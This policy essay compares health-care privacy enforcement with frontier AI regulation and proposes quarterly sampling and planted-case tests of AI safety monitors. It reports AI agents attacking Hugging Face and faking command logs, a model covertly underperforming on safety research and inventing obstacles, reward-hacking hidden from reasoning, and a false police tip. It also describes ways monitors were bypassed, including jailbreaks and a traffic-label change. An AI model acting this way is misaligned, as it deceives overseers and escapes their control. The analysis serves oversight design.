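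Hospital price disclosure is a better test because the penalty changed while visibility stayed the same. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals to publish their prices online, and it raised the penalties for failing to do so. *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties* found that the increase was associated with higher compliance, which visibility alone can't explain. After two years, 87.7 percent of hospitals had released the rates they negotiate with private insurers, although CMS had penalized only two hospitals, both in one system. A commercial data company estimated compliance at only 65 percent in October 2022, so the level depends on how compliance is defined. The study also estimated that another $1.4 million in penalties per hospital would raise compliance above 95 percent.

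Hospitals responded to the encryption exemption even though patients cannot see whether a laptop is encrypted. Angst and colleagues also cite research finding that hospitals were more likely to adopt quality programs in substance when an accrediting body was actively inspecting them.

How visible a duty is also depends on people inside the organization, because someone has to decide that an incident is a reportable breach. *To Report or Not Report Health Care Data Breaches* (2020) surveyed 123 privacy officers to see how their knowledge, their organization's earlier breaches and the wording of a scenario affected that decision.

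The most likely explanation is that visibility and penalties multiply each other's effects. CMS can change behavior by penalizing two hospitals when anyone can check a hospital's website. If the only check is an audit expected once every 17,610 years, the penalty would have to be about $21 million before a $1,199 risk analysis paid for itself. HIPAA's highest yearly cap for a single requirement adds up to only about $13 million over six years.

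## What frontier AI developers must show today

OCR can examine only a small fraction of the organizations that HIPAA covers each year, but so few companies train the most capable AI models that a regulator could check all of them annually. California's and New York's laws, however, depend mostly on documents that developers write about themselves. The European Union gives its regulator more power to test models directly, and since October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI have been arranging for outside researchers to work inside their companies.

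### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, or escaping its developer's control. The computing threshold is simple to apply but leaves out equally dangerous models trained with less computation.

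The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the main duties:

- Large developers publish a safety framework describing how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using models inside the company.
- Before releasing a new model, a developer publishes a report on it. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.
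- Large developers also send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
- Developers report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Developers may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework and implement it. HHS lost the M.D. Anderson case over the word "implement", but California's law doesn't rely on that word alone. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework or makes a materially false statement about complying. The law doesn't require evidence that the controls worked over any period.

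The developer also writes the framework it has to follow. A company that promises to run its weapons filter on every route to a model breaks that promise if it forgets one route, but it is much harder to catch in a violation if it promises only "appropriate safeguards." The HHS judge's approach to M.D. Anderson had the same flaw. The fine probably does little to correct it, because $1 million is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

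The attorney general can sue but has no routine way to find out whether a control ran. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly independent audit, but SB 53 dropped that requirement. The state will have to rely on published documents, incident reports and employees who come forward. The two former executives who brought the case against Coffey Health System stood to collect a share of the money recovered, while SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation but offers them no reward.

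### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties without "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

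The final act closely follows California's law, with a few differences that Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as important. The law firm Davis Polk lists duties to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents, but does not list an outside audit. Large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks.

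The amendments also weakened the penalties. The bill lawmakers passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Hochul announced the agreement, she put the maximums at $1 million and $3 million.

New York's main advantage over California is its regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules for AI developers as well as enforce the act. Its cybersecurity rule requires financial companies to certify every year that they materially complied during the previous calendar year, or to admit that they didn't, and to keep the records behind the statement. That is still an attestation, but it covers a stated period and someone has to sign it. The department could ask AI developers for something similar, though the act doesn't require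 it to.

Both state laws face federal opposition. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal state laws, so the agencies would need to win in court or Congress would need to pass a law overriding them. A developer that expects either to happen soon has less reason to spend on compliance.

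### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that offers such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly postpone rules for other systems, such as AI used in hiring, and would not change either date.

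The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that don't must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, commits to carrying it out, and gives it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit for these models. Before releasing a model, it sends the office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

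Signatories also agree to keep monitoring a model after release and to update the report if they have reason to think its argument no longer holds. Of the rules in force, this comes closest to requiring evidence that covers a period of time. But the company still collects the evidence and decides when its argument has failed.

The AI Office can check the company's account by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, or appointing outside experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers matter only if the office uses them. OCR can also issue subpoenas, but it issued none in 2024.

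OpenAI has written one governance framework for California and Europe. The framework groups California's catastrophic risks with Europe's systemic risks and applies the same process to released models and, in some cases, to models OpenAI uses only internally.

### The federal testing framework

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" through which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the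 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Losing a flagship product for almost three weeks probably costs a developer much more than a $1 million fine, so federal testers have leverage. But a test before release, like eClinicalWorks's certification, can only show how a product behaves at that point. Outsiders don't know what the government's testers look at or what would count as failing. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

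| Rule | In force | What the developer provides | Must it follow its own document? | Evidence that controls worked over a period | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Framework, model reports, risk assessments, incident reports | Yes, and false statements about it can bring a fine | Not required | Attorney general, through a lawsuit |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Much the same, plus filings with the state | Yes | Not required, though the regulator can write rules | Department of Financial Services |
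| EU, AI Act and code | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Yes, if it signs the code | Partly, through monitoring after release | AI Office, including its own tests |
| US federal framework | 2026, voluntary | Access to models before release | Not public | Not public | Federal government |

### METR's staff at Anthropic

The companies have gone further than US law requires. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) connects this access to a commitment the company made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture.

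Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, office space and internal tools, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian-language report, quotes Anthropic as encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

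METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. Anthropic decides whether something belongs in a category, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed.

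Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. METR has similar daily access, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to make changes. On the other hand, METR publishes its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential.

The redactions have already mattered. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

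Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and trade committee, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). The committee must therefore take the evidence on trust, although it is trusting METR and not only Anthropic.

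METR's public criticism of Anthropic gives some reason for that trust. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

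In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much deeper access, METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These reviews test whether the company's reasoning about danger is sound, much as OCR grades a hospital's risk analysis, though the reviewers are much better informed. They don't establish whether a particular safeguard, such as a filter or an access limit, ran all year.

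### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed the disclosure that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations that would send staff. The table draws on their announcements and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

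| Assessor | What it will examine | Access or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, including failures that existing monitors may have missed; a test of the monitors is planned | Saved versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
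| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo and METR come closest to testing whether controls operated. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which concerns what happened over a period rather than what a policy requires. METR will look for failures in a real training run where OpenAI already had monitors. Goodfire's role is different, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

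The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

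Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before talking substantively. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The Coffey case depended on executives who knew what the documents left out. OpenAI employees with similar knowledge may be reluctant to speak if the company must be told first, though a company has fair reasons to control who hears its secrets.

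What Apollo can publish also depends on OpenAI's cooperation. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

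Transluce has a similar right, and it will publish which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it refused. Transluce has access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers its computing costs.

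These terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered outside testers a year earlier. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get the company's written approval for research publications. An assessor is more independent if it can publish unfavorable findings and say what the company withheld without permission.

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these terms with their assessors, and no US law requires either company to keep them next year. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

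### Three failures that the companies reported

Companies disclosed three recent cases in which one of their own controls or training runs did not work as intended. The first was at Google. Developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, partly to check whether it is cheating on its tasks. Google avoids penalizing this reasoning because a penalty could teach the model to write something else. In one training run, however, a penalty for taking shortcuts applied to the written reasoning by accident.

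Google described the mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have concluded that the model had improved. Google had a sound policy, but its software didn't follow it in this run. The public learned of this because Google chose to present it as a lesson. SB 53's duty to report incidents probably wouldn't have required Google to disclose it, because nobody was hurt.

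OpenAI had monitors in use, but they missed its GPT-6 Astra model doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) compared its results on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

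OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior, and the company did not find the exact cause. It linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The case is a problem for any rule that accepts logs as proof, because a complete and accurate log could have shown that the monitors ran every day without showing how much they missed. Employees who looked closely at the model's work were a better check here than the monitors. METR's planned assessment at OpenAI, announced 12 days after this report, targets the same kind of failure.

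Anthropic's failure was slow detection. In July 2026 its Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic (October 2026) included the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its models' actions on real websites. The company called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

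Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Suspending internet access was a strong repair, and faster than most in the health care record. But it only limited what the models could do and didn't address how long the company took to notice the tip.

State law would have done little to shorten that delay. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident covers a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a tip that went into a spam folder caused neither. Even for an incident that qualifies, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers it. As with hospitals under the Breach Notification Rule, a company that takes two months to notice an incident hasn't missed the deadline.

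## Writing an operating-effectiveness requirement for AI developers

Neither California's nor New York's law requires evidence that a developer's controls worked over a period. The record of health care privacy enforcement suggests how a regulator could write such a requirement. It could, for example, cover a monitor that checks what people and AI agents do with a company's models and flags dangerous use, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers or a request for help making a pathogen.

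### A requirement for one monitor

| Element | What the developer would have to do | Health care case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Run a monitor that checks every session for listed dangers and sends each flag to a person who can stop the session | M.D. Anderson, where the court accepted "a mechanism" that had not protected the lost devices |
| Systems | Cover every route to its most capable models, including internal tests and products of acquired companies | Change Healthcare's one unprotected portal |
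| Period | Keep the monitor running every day and file results every quarter | Azul Vision's lists of all records requests, due every 90 days |
| Test | Let outside examiners sample sessions and plant dangerous cases the developer has not seen | eClinicalWorks, which knew its 16 test codes, and WellPoint, which refused a scan |
| Allowed failure | Leave under 0.1 percent of sessions unmonitored and catch at least 80 percent of planted cases, after allowing for chance | The Fifth Circuit's imaginary organization with a million USB drives |
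| Duty to fix | Close a gap or shut the route within 7 days, then pass the same test within 30 | Premera, where the auditors reported no second scan |
| Consequence | Put no new model on a failed route until it passes, and pay a daily penalty fixed in advance | The Perry Johnson settlement, with $9.7 million due if reforms fail |

A regulator would have to defend the exact figures it chose, but the rule needs some figure in each place. HHS gave no figure for encryption in the M.D. Anderson case.

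The list of systems is probably the hardest element to get right. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. The monitoring did not cover agents running outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and a bug left out the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of learning of it, so a seven-day limit isn't harsh for a simple gap. To find routes the developer has forgotten, examiners could compare its list with its records of computing use, because every session runs on some chip. This works only if those records are good, and METR found that developers vary in how thoroughly they track internal computing.

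The rule must also guarantee examiners access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days in OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed on seven questions beforehand, that the investigators could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything nonpublic. Under terms like these, a developer can cooperate and still keep examiners away from the failed control, as WellPoint did when it let auditors in but did not allow their scanner.

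Bank supervision is a better model than OCR for setting the consequences of a failed test. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), bank supervisors can take measures ranging from a letter to the withdrawal of a license, and they use the milder ones a thousand times for each time they use the strongest. Its cautionary example is Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023 after the Swiss regulator had voiced concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. OCR had a similar weakness when it rarely followed up on the audits with the worst results. If a failed test automatically triggers the milder measures, an understaffed regulator doesn't have to decide each time whether to act.

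### Counting the sessions a monitor skipped

Examiners would draw sessions at random from billing or computing records, not from the monitor's own log, which wouldn't contain the sessions it skipped. For each one they would check whether the monitor ran. If the monitor skips a share *p* of all sessions, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no skipped session is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 95 percent confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with a clean sample is the *p* that gives such a sample a 5 percent chance of occurring. It is roughly 3 divided by *n*, the number of sessions sampled. The limit is therefore about 1 percent after 300 sessions without a failure and about 0.1 percent after 3,000.

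A rule that allows no misses in the sample would often fail good developers. A monitor that skips one session in 10,000 has a tenth of the misses that the 0.1 percent limit allows, yet a sample of 3,000 sessions would include at least one miss about 26 percent of the time. A much better rule would sample 10,000 sessions and allow up to four misses. The good monitor would then pass more than 99 percent of the time, and a monitor right at the limit would pass only about 3 percent of the time. Since a computer can do the matching, the larger sample should cost little more.

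This answers Oldham's objection about the million USB drives, since three missed drives would be far inside the allowance.

An overall rate can still hide a route with no monitoring. Suppose such a route carries 0.05 percent of traffic. A sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about five from that route, and the developer would still pass about 44 percent of the time. So the examiners should also draw 300 sessions from each route, which would expose the unmonitored one. For example, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 percent of traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning didn't run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face.

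Examiners should count a session with no record as a miss. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimated that about 10 percent of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

### Planting known bad cases

Random sampling shows whether the monitor ran, but it is a weak test of whether the monitor recognizes dangerous sessions. If one session in 100,000 is dangerous, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Examiners therefore have to create dangerous test sessions themselves, much as HHS's testers sent 2,171 phishing emails to a hospital's staff.

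If examiners plant 200 known bad cases and the monitor catches 170, the catch rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 89 percent. Under a rule that the lower end must reach 80 percent, this monitor fails, because it needed to catch 172. With 1,000 planted cases and the same catch rate, the interval would be about 83 to 87 percent and the monitor would pass. The rule would therefore give developers who are confident in their monitors a good incentive to want larger tests.

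The 80 percent floor is roughly what developers can reach now. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80 percent, and METR found that letting monitors read a model's written reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent. Those figures come from different sets of cases, so a regulator would have to reset the floor once examiners had results from a common set.

Examiners also need to count flags on ordinary sessions, because a weak monitor could catch all 200 cases by flagging everything. At 10 million sessions a day, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce 100,000 flags, far more than people could read carefully. A case should count as caught only if the flag reaches someone with the power to act, say within an hour, which is the limit HHS proposed for cutting off a departing employee's access.

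The time limit matters because a session the monitor flags can fail to reach a person. Charnock and colleagues point out that later filters may discard it. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarizing and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it occasionally updates filters without measuring how many more cases they miss.

Examiners should also report the results by type of danger. An 85 percent average could mean that monitors caught 98 of 100 hacking cases but 72 of 100 biology cases, and those two results deserve different responses.

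### What a determined attacker can still do

Both figures describe how the monitor performs on cases that somebody else chose. A determined attacker can choose the cases and keep trying, so neither figure limits what they can achieve. If each attempt has a 15 percent chance of getting through, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 80 percent after ten attempts and 96 percent after twenty. Closing an account after its first flag would help a lot, unless the attacker can easily open new ones.

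Attackers also adapt when their attempts fail. Anthropic tested a training monitor on examples of models cheating to earn reward, and the monitor reliably caught around 90 percent. Anthropic then had a model rewrite the caught examples over several rounds while reading the monitor's reasoning, and about 40 percent of the examples fell below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard, since outsiders normally can't read the monitor's reasoning. But METR found that basic jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked reliably against Anthropic's monitors of internal agents even when the monitors were given a warning about the attack.

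The coverage figure has the same weakness. METR could make an agent's traffic bypass Anthropic's monitoring by changing one setting that labeled where the traffic came from. Ordinary users have no reason to change that setting, so a random sample of their sessions could show nearly perfect coverage while an agent that changed it went unmonitored.

An attacker may also corrupt the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents learned to fake the record of the commands they ran, and METR and Redwood found such techniques in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. A monitor that reads only transcripts would have evaluated actions that never took place. Examiners can reduce this risk by comparing transcripts with logs that the agents can't write to.

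A regulator could add an attack test, in which skilled people spend a fixed number of weeks trying to get dangerous work past the monitor and report how long it took. The result still wouldn't put an upper limit on what attackers could do, because the next team may be better. HHS's contractor found a flaw at a Southeastern hospital that earlier outside testers had missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that monitoring has substantial limitations and that misuse methods keep changing, which is why developers rely on several safeguards at once. The test figures are good for catching neglect and comparing quarters, but they are poor evidence that nobody can get past the monitor.

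### Existing proposals

Several groups have proposed outside reviews of frontier developers, and they differ mainly in how far the reviewer goes beyond documents.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an independent reviewer assesses whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. In the approach closest to ordinary auditing, the company first turns each vague commitment into specific controls, and the reviewer then tests a random selection of them. In the paper's example, the company commits to keeping a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, accurate after release. The controls include assigning two staff members to monitor it and reviewing threats every quarter.

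The example's scoring sheet records only "yes" or "no" for whether each control is implemented. A reviewer could learn from it that two people have the job, but not that they noticed a problem in March. The most thorough version of the wider proposal can do better because it includes system logs and tests of live systems, repeated every 12 months. The cheapest version relies on documents such as organization charts and board minutes, and is close to an OCR desk audit. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that such a review would give limited assurance. The sample rule's release condition comes from their suggestion that a company could delay some releases until it complies in key areas. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to compliance reviews.

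*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing the whole company, because an audit of its best-known product can miss an internal model with fewer safeguards. The paper defines four levels of assurance and gives only rough cost estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors would examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Models through an outside connection, company statements, some interviews | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
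| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, incident records, interviews across teams, repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, records of all computing use, continuous automated checks | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware, several independent teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

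In January 2026 they recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The monitor test in the sample rule would need roughly level 2 access, plus the continuous checks of level 3 for one control. A regulator could therefore require strong evidence for a few important controls well before anyone can audit a whole company as thoroughly.

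Charnock and colleagues' proposal comes closest to the sample rule. They want examiners inside the company to test whether its monitors cover the riskiest activity, detect harmful behavior and get flags to a reviewer in time. The examiners would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. If the company ignored a serious finding, they could take it to the board. The proposal sets no pass mark or penalty. That is understandable for a voluntary scheme, but a developer could host excellent examiners and publish a 60 percent catch rate without having to improve it.

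Other proposals cover parts of this arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have examiners try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. That suits a numerical requirement, since a claim like "we monitor 99.9 percent of sessions" is easy to disprove if it is false. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for several independent organizations at each company, with full control over what they publish and no payment that depends on their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes internal auditors who report directly to the board. These auditors could run the sampling every week, and outside examiners could check a portion of their work.

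Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. California dropped this requirement after the veto of SB 1047. SB 315 doesn't specify whether the auditor must test systems or can just read documents, and the health care record suggests that this will determine how useful the audits are.

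### Where the comparison with health care fails

Verification is much easier with so few developers. Twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by May 2025, so a regulator could examine every one each quarter. A test of 300 sessions detects a control that fails in 1 percent of sessions about 95 percent of the time, so a penalty only about 5 percent larger than what the company saved by leaving the gap would make neglect unprofitable. OCR's desk audits reached so few organizations that the penalty would have had to be thousands of times larger than the saving to deter neglect.

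But AI systems change much faster than hospitals do. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, a 12-month record covers three models, two of which are no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company can relax a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, also reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

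Whether evidence remains valid after a model change depends on what it measures. Coverage is a property of the company's systems, so a good record on a route can carry over when a new model arrives there, just as a hospital's encryption record survives the purchase of new laptops. A catch rate also depends on the model, so it does not carry over. OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads reasoning may catch less on the newer model even if the monitor is unchanged. Examiners should repeat the planted cases whenever the developer changes the model or the monitor, and the old catch rate should lapse as soon as either changes. Brundage and colleagues call a similar idea live certification.

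Models may also behave differently during a test, whereas a laptop's encryption does not change because an auditor is present. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' awareness of testing among the reasons that examining only the finished model is insufficient. OpenAI found that Astra, when prompted to do so, can deliberately underperform on tests in ways that evade monitors built to detect it. In health care, the vendor knew the test, as with eClinicalWorks. With AI, the developer may know it, and so may the model being monitored or the monitor, which is often a model too. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the risk of deception as the "Volkswagen problem".

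Planted cases are less vulnerable to this when the danger comes from a human customer, because examiners can open ordinary accounts and write as customers do. When the danger comes from the model itself, examiners could replay real incidents from the company's own logs, or compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work. METR's assessment at OpenAI will partly avoid the problem by looking for failures in a real training run.

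Goyal and colleagues offer some evidence on what access examiners need to detect cheating by the developer. They trained 1,500 models and simulated a company that sometimes answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the models' inner layers helped most in catching this, while more queries and computing helped more in measuring whether a model treated two groups equally. The models were tiny and their inputs simple, so the result may not hold at full scale. Still, it is a reason to give examiners access beyond the connection that customers use.

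The largest difference is that some AI harms are severe and can't be undone. Health privacy law tolerates some irreversible harm, since nobody can recall stolen records, but patients can take precautions once they are notified. A released pathogen is much worse, and penalties after the fact would do little good. At 10 million sessions a day, a 0.1 percent allowance leaves 10,000 unmonitored. For the worst dangers, a regulator should set a tighter limit, have the system halt suspicious sessions before a person reviews them, and require other controls behind the monitor. If another control independently stops half of what the monitor misses, a 15 percent miss rate falls to 7.5 percent. In practice the two would probably miss some of the same sessions, so the gain would be smaller.

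### Cost, secrecy, checklists and scarce examiners

Cost is the easiest objection to answer. If strong examination cost each company $5 million a year, in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate, twelve companies would pay $60 million a year in total. By comparison, HHS estimated that its Security Rule rewrite would cost $9 billion in the first year. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for California to count it as large, $5 million is 1 percent of revenue, a noticeable but manageable expense. The estimate could easily be too low. METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools alone to analyze the Hugging Face incident, and the planned two days on site grew to six. A levy on developers, like the one that funds some bank supervision, could pay for the examinations and would also keep companies from choosing and paying their own examiners.

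Secrecy is a more serious concern, because examiners would see things that competitors and foreign governments want. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a faulty setting during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's data. But examiners can run the monitor test on company laptops in company offices, without anyone removing sensitive material from the building. They can check coverage from a record that the monitor ran, without reading customers' conversations, and planting cases requires no access to the model's weights. The public would need only a few numbers each quarter, such as sessions sampled and skipped, cases planted and caught, and days taken to repair each gap.

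Some secrecy would still be harmful, because others would find it hard to verify a catch rate published without the planted cases, as with METR's redacted November assessment. A second examiner bound by the same confidentiality could repeat part of the test.

Any written requirement can become a checklist. Auditors of model providers who follow a guideline from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assess whether technical safeguards "are in place" and review reports such as SOC 2. These checks are useful, but a company could pass them with a monitor that rarely catches anything. A required catch rate on unseen cases would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork.

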